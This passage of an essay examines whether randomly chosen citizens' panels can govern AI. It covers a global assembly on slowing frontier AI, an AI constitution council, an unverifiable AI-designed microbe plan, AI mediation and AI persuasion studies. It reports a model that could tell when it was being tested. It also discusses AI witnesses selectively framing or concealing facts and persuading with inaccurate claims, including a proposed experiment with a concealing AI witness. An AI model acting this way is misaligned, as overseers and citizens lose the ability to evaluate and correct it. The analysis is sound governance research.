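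Fishkin says the agents forum is "building trust" as well as better technology. Those aims can conflict, since an informed public might conclude that some products do not deserve its trust.

Public funding does not remove the problem. The Belgian government wanted AI to help digitise industry and make Europe more competitive, and EPFL has an interest in research funding. If Ireland held the citizens' assembly on AI that some people there have called for, its government would also set the terms. Whoever pays, the organisers could let participants add their own questions after the first day, as the Scottish jurors did, and publish any that the sponsor refused to include. Participants might then ask whether anyone should build AI systems far more capable than today's, which is the subject of proposals for a global assembly on frontier AI.

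## Does the evidence extend to questions that no human expert understands?

The recent AI forums asked members what chatbots and agents should be allowed to do, and members could picture the answers. Some people now want randomly chosen citizens to decide much larger questions about AI, with help from AI systems. How far the evidence from earlier panels supports this depends on what the new panels would be judging.

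Some questions are about AI, such as how fast companies should develop it, and human experts understand much of the matter, though not all of it. In other questions, which can be called superhuman-scale, an AI system proposes options, and no human can check what they would lead to or why one is better than another. None of the panels described so far faced a superhuman-scale question, so any claim about how a panel would cope with one is an extrapolation.

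### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for slower progress in the most capable AI systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, answered eleven days later that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down. Each fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. (Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Landemore and Tang had already argued for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens in an essay for Fortune (2023), written with Andrew Sorota.)

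They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two rivals, racing ahead is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from slowing down and 6 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 60%. Reassuring each company that the other will slow down can therefore end the race. This could not work in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing would be worth more even to a company certain that its rival had stopped.

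Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need a way to verify each other's pace and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would help with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

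Their argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. A government that believes this may prefer leading to a shared slowdown, and would then keep racing even if an assembly convinced it that its rival had stopped. The assembly also could not inspect a training run itself, so it would be better placed to judge how much risk is acceptable than to check whether the evaluators are right.

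How much risk to accept, and for what benefit, is a question of the first kind. Company researchers, outside evaluators and critics could all testify about it, although their understanding has gaps. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether it was safe. A panel can still use such testimony, because "We do not know whether this is safe" is a clear statement about the state of knowledge. The panels on geoengineering heard many similar statements.

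An assembly's vote to slow AI down would not show much by itself. In the five American polls that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of adults, depending on the wording, already said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Organisers would have to survey the members beforehand to learn how the assembly had changed their views.

Lay people have ruled on a feared technology before. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared it could cause a plague. The city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. Scientists argued publicly on both sides. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards close to those that scientists had recommended at a conference in 1975.

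Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), an opinion piece, calls this a vindication of public trust and credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry. But a thriving industry does not show that the board judged the risks correctly. The board's agreement with the scientists does not show this either, since it may have deferred to them. Still, the board's position resembled that of an assembly on the pace of AI, because nobody knew how dangerous the research was, but many people could explain how it worked and what worried them.

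### A council to choose AI constitutions

An AI constitution sets out the values and rules a developer wants a model to follow. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three AI constitutions. Members would receive a three-month briefing and then serve for two years.

The Council would choose three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, by research organisations, and by members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The federal government would then buy only models that follow one of the three. A company could refuse, but it would give up those contracts. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, point out that public bodies, including the Los Angeles Superior Court, already use AI for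 everyday work.

This is also a question of the first kind. People can read a constitution, and researchers can train models on different ones and compare how they behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did something similar on a small scale in 2023, when they gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model's outputs were less biased in some areas than those of the standard model. This shows that a developer can use principles from the public, but not that a panel can tell a good constitution from a bad one.

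Three months is longer than most panels have had to learn. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on one source of advice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would help to compile and vet the training material, analyse the submissions, and suggest amendments if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate. Frazier stresses that it would not choose the constitutions. But members with many drafts to read would probably drop any that the Center had called risky, and his sketch includes nobody to contradict the Center. It would help to let the people who submitted a draft answer the Center's criticism in front of the Council.

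A constitution also describes what a developer wants from a model, and the model may behave differently in a situation nobody foresaw. As models become more capable, the Center's staff will find it harder to tell the Council what effects each text would have.

### What the successful panels had

The table lists six conditions present in the more successful cases, with an assessment of whether an assembly on the pace of AI would also have them. Nobody has tested the effect of removing each condition separately, so some may matter less than others.

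| Condition | A case in which it held | An assembly on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses who understand the subject | Lecturers in British Columbia could explain how each system turns votes into seats | Partly: developers know how they train a model, but not always why it behaves as it does |
| Rival witnesses who can expose each other's errors | Scientists disagreed openly in Cambridge | Yes, if the organisers invite them |
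| Few options that people can describe | British Columbia's members finished with three electoral systems | Yes, if the choice is whether to slow down and on what conditions |
| Familiar values | Texans weighed cost against clean power | Mostly: safety, prosperity and national security |
| Enough time | British Columbia's members had twelve weekends to learn and decide | Possibly, though companies may release new models while it meets |
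| Later correction of mistakes | The province could have changed its electoral system back | Partly: governments can end a slowdown, but may not be able to undo a disaster |

The first kind of question therefore looks like a harder version of the questions panels have considered before. The evidence still applies, but less strongly, mainly because the witnesses know less and some mistakes would be permanent.

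### A plan that nobody can check

Suppose a future government asks an AI system, far better at biology than any human, how to reverse global warming. The system designs thousands of mixtures of soil microbes that would take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it underground, and it recommends one, Mix A. It forecasts that Mix A would remove a century's emissions in 30 years, with some loss of farm yields and wild plants. Biologists confirm that the microbes store carbon in a greenhouse, but they cannot follow the system's calculation of how the microbes would evolve and spread in open soil. Once released, the microbes could not be collected again. The government asks a panel of 100 citizens whether to release them.

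The panel can question the biologists, but only about the greenhouse. Only the AI system can offer evidence about the next 30 years. Members could fall back on its track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. If the system has made 100 forecasts about small trials and all of them came true, its real error rate could still be about 3%, because a system that errs that often has roughly a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). This also assumes that the next case is like the previous ones, but a permanent release across a continent is not much like a small trial. If the system can also recognise a test, as Rodriguez says Astra often could, its record in tests is even weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

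A second AI system could look for faults in Mix A. This might help a great deal, because people can often recognise a mistake that they could never have found themselves. If the second system predicted that the microbes would kill clover at a certain temperature, the biologists could test this by heating the greenhouse. But if the two systems produced different 30-year forecasts, the members could not tell which was right. Matching forecasts would be evidence only if the second system could have caught the first one's error, and systems trained in similar ways may miss the same errors. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and they tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than people's do. That finding concerns values, not forecasts,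 but it is a reason to doubt that consulting several models is like consulting several independent people.

There are also many options. The AI system discarded thousands of mixtures before the panel met, using criteria that the members did not set and might have rejected. They could ask to see the runner-up, but they would still depend on the system to identify it.

Members can judge best when the values at stake are familiar. People know what it means to care about food, wild flowers and the climate their grandchildren will live in, and they don't need to understand microbes to say which they would give up first. Some plans would put even this ability in doubt. If Mix A slowly produced a landscape unlike any that exists, members would have to judge something they had never seen, as the American panels did with brain implants.

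More time helps when members can use it to learn what the experts know, but much less when the experts can't answer the question either. The biologists could run further trials, but nobody can compare a 30-year forecast with the outcome until the 30 years have passed.

People can correct a mistake only if they notice it and can undo it. If British Columbia had adopted the single transferable vote, voters would have seen the results after one election. If wild plants declined 40 years after the microbes' release, scientists might not be able to tell whether the microbes were responsible, and they could not remove the microbes even if they knew. A verdict can also be hard to correct for social reasons. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hypothetical example of a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s that called global warming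 a long-term problem. People might then have treated the matter as settled, and the post raises the concern that an early global assembly on AI could have the same effect.

The microbe plan is an extreme case. If the AI system had designed microbes that die within a week unless someone feeds them, the government could release them in one valley, watch the results, and stop if necessary. Nobody would understand the forecast any better, but the panel would be approving a trial rather than a permanent change, so several of the missing conditions would matter less.

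### Does the panel need to understand the plan?

The best case for optimism is that members need to understand only what is at stake. A patient can sensibly agree to an operation without understanding anaesthetics if she knows what the operation is for, what might go wrong and how likely that is. Earlier panels also took much on trust. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to emergencies. One assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do, and another could review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately, without either having to diagnose a technical failure.

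A panel could treat the microbe plan in the same way. It might rule that the chance of a widespread crop failure must not exceed 1 in 10,000 and leave the choice of mixture to the AI system. This is Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts, with the AI system in the experts' role, and it has the same drawbacks.

The comparison with the patient also leaves out why her trust is reasonable. Other surgeons can judge whether the operation suits her, the hospital counts how many patients die, and thousands of people have had it before. She doesn't need to understand the operation herself, but someone other than her surgeon must be able to check it, and nobody can check the microbe plan.

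A small calculation shows how much this matters. Say that the AI system puts the chance of a crop failure at 1 in a million, far below the panel's limit. Say also that there is a 1% chance that the forecast is worthless, and that the chance of a crop failure would then be 1 in 10. The overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Almost all of the danger comes from the possibility that the system is wrong, and its own forecast barely affects the result. The panel's limit still means something, but whether the plan meets it depends on how far to trust the system.

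Sceptics have a further objection, which would apply even if every forecast were accurate. Somebody has to decide what to tell the panel. Suppose that the runner-up is called Mix B, and that these four forecasts are all correct:

| | Mix A | Mix B |
|---|---|---|
| Years to remove a century's emissions | 30 | 45 |
| Fall in farm yields | 2% | 6% |
| Wild plant species lost | 300 | 100 |
| Chance that the microbes spread to the sea | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

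Mix A is the obvious choice if a briefing gives only the first two rows, and Mix B is the obvious choice if it gives only the last two. Neither briefing contains a false statement, and the panel's vote would look equally thoughtful in both cases.

When there are only four rows, the remedy is to show members all of them. But a release on this scale would have thousands of consequences, and members could consider perhaps a dozen, so whoever chose the dozen would largely make the decision.

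Human organisers have this power too, and some used it badly, but other people could discover what they had left out. When Danish experts told a panel that nobody could patent a medical treatment, anyone who read the European Patent Convention could have found the omission. In the microbe case, only the AI system has the full list of consequences.

Optimists can answer that an honest system would pick the consequences that matter most to the members, and that members could ask it which fact would be most likely to change their minds. But to answer that, the system would need fairly good information about the members' values, which the government convened the panel to find out. Members would also have to rely on the answer being truthful. So the disagreement is about whether people can tell when an AI system is giving them an honest and balanced account. If they can, the optimists are mostly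 right, even about plans that nobody understands.

### AI as moderator and mediator

AI could also supply some of the help that human experts cannot. It might run the discussion, draft the group's conclusions or give evidence, but success in one of these jobs is a poor predictor of success in the others.

Running the discussion is the easiest part, and software already did it in Meta's chatbot forum. A moderator that only shares out speaking time doesn't need to understand the subject, so it could run a panel on microbes just as well as one on chatbots. But the members would still need another way to find out whether Mix A is safe.

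The best-known attempt at drafting is the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafts a statement meant to express what the opinions have in common, the members criticise the draft, and the model revises it. The researchers collected people's reactions to drafts over several rounds and used them to train the model to write statements that would win the highest possible approval from the group.

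The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the mediation. People who only shared their opinions with each other did not move closer together, so hearing what others think cannot explain the whole effect. But agreement is not one of the tests of an informed judgment, and members who move closer together may have understood each other better or may have settled for attractive wording, as the Danish panels sometimes seem to have done.

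Much of the later discussion concerns what such a tool is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little research has measured how well language models perform such tasks. Language models have improved considerably since 2024, so a new version would probably write better statements, but better statements would not show whether the members had reasoned better.

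Taiwan has used AI drafting in a real decision. Fraudsters were running advertisements in which AI imitated the businessman Jensen Huang. According to Tang, then the digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and drew 447 people by lot from the volunteers. They deliberated in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined the rooms' proposals the same day. About 85% of the members supported the result, which included making platforms liable for losses from deepfake advertisements. Parliament passed a law, and Tang says such advertisements had fallen by 94% by 2025.

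Tang is reporting on Tang's own project, and other measures may have contributed to the fall. The AI system's role was also modest. It merged people's proposals about a fraud they understood, and the people in a room could have objected if it had left out their main idea.

Landemore would use AI drafting on a far larger scale. She proposes that the big AI companies ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, and that several models turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, national assemblies and a global one, ideally combined with referendums, could ratify, amend or replace it. She admits that the models are biased and that nobody can see exactly how they turn the answers into a text. Her remedy, which is sensible for a document about what people want, is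 to follow the fast AI draft with slower human deliberation so that people can correct the models' mistakes.

### Why testifying is different

A member can tell whether an AI system has stated her opinion correctly, because nobody knows better than she does what she thinks. But no one in the room can tell whether the system is right that Mix A will not reach the sea.

The training differs too, because Tessler and colleagues aimed for high approval ratings. That goal is reasonable for a summary, since members who approve of a statement of their common views have good grounds to think it fair. It would be dangerous for testimony, because people may approve of a comforting forecast whether or not it is true. The blog post *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024) reports Tessler as saying that the system learned to mediate and not to persuade, so an organiser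 who asked it for facts would be using it for a different purpose.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments on AI as a witness. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with either a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

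| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap in persuasiveness but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The gap between the AI and the debaters who had practised closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

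The likely explanation is the number of claims the AI made. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

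That last result is the most worrying for a panel, because members who had heard a misleading account of Mix A might leave the session feeling well informed, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem. Landemore writes that the legitimacy of deliberation rests on justifications that people can relate to and evaluate, and she thinks that several models together could provide them. The result also weakens that hope. A language model can probably give a readable justification for almost any plan, but people may not be able to evaluate it, particularly if the real reasons for the plan are too complicated for anyone to follow.

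Panel members should be harder to mislead than the listeners in these experiments, who chatted alone, for a median of 14 minutes, with no opposing witness and no other participants to say that a number sounded wrong. An AI witness would not necessarily be inaccurate, since some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

Most of the effect also faded. The researchers questioned their participants again in September 2026, mostly about ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading would come too late to help a panel that votes on the same weekend as it hears the testimony. A simple precaution would be to ask members to vote again some months later, before a government does anything irreversible.

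Organisers could also limit an AI witness to the length and pace of a human one, and have people check its claims before the panel hears them. Both measures would work quite well for questions about the pace of AI or the choice of a constitution. For the microbe plan, the limits on length and pace would still help, but the checkers would be no more able to assess the claims than the biologists were. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly, and his warning applies even to questions that humans understand.

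### Changing the question

A government could ask the panel when, if ever, officials should act on forecasts that nobody can check, rather than whether to release Mix A. Human witnesses can report how developers trained the system, how often its earlier forecasts failed, whether testers can detect deception, and what would be lost by waiting. This turns part of a superhuman-scale question into one of the first kind, for which the record of lay panels is some guide.

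The members might then allow only plans that officials can reverse, or only those whose early results biologists can test. This would again be conditional approval, and here the conditions would affect which plans could go ahead. But if Mix A would do everything the AI system forecasts, a panel that insisted on checkable plans would leave the world to warm for decades longer. Human experts could not tell the members how likely that forecast was to be right, so even the revised question contains a part that nobody can answer for them.

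Researchers could find out how panels would behave with a superhuman adviser before one exists, by choosing a subject that some humans understand and keeping those humans away from the panel. For example, one panel could choose an electoral system with the help of lecturers, as British Columbia's did. A second, drawn from the same population, would hear only AI witnesses, and the researchers would instruct one of these to conceal a serious drawback of the system it recommends. Because the researchers would know the drawback, they could see whether the members discover it, and whether a rival AI witness, a slower pace or a few more weekends makes them more likely to. The chat experiments suggest that many would miss it, but participants in those experiments had a quarter of an hour alone, while panel members would have several weekends and could discuss the evidence with each other.
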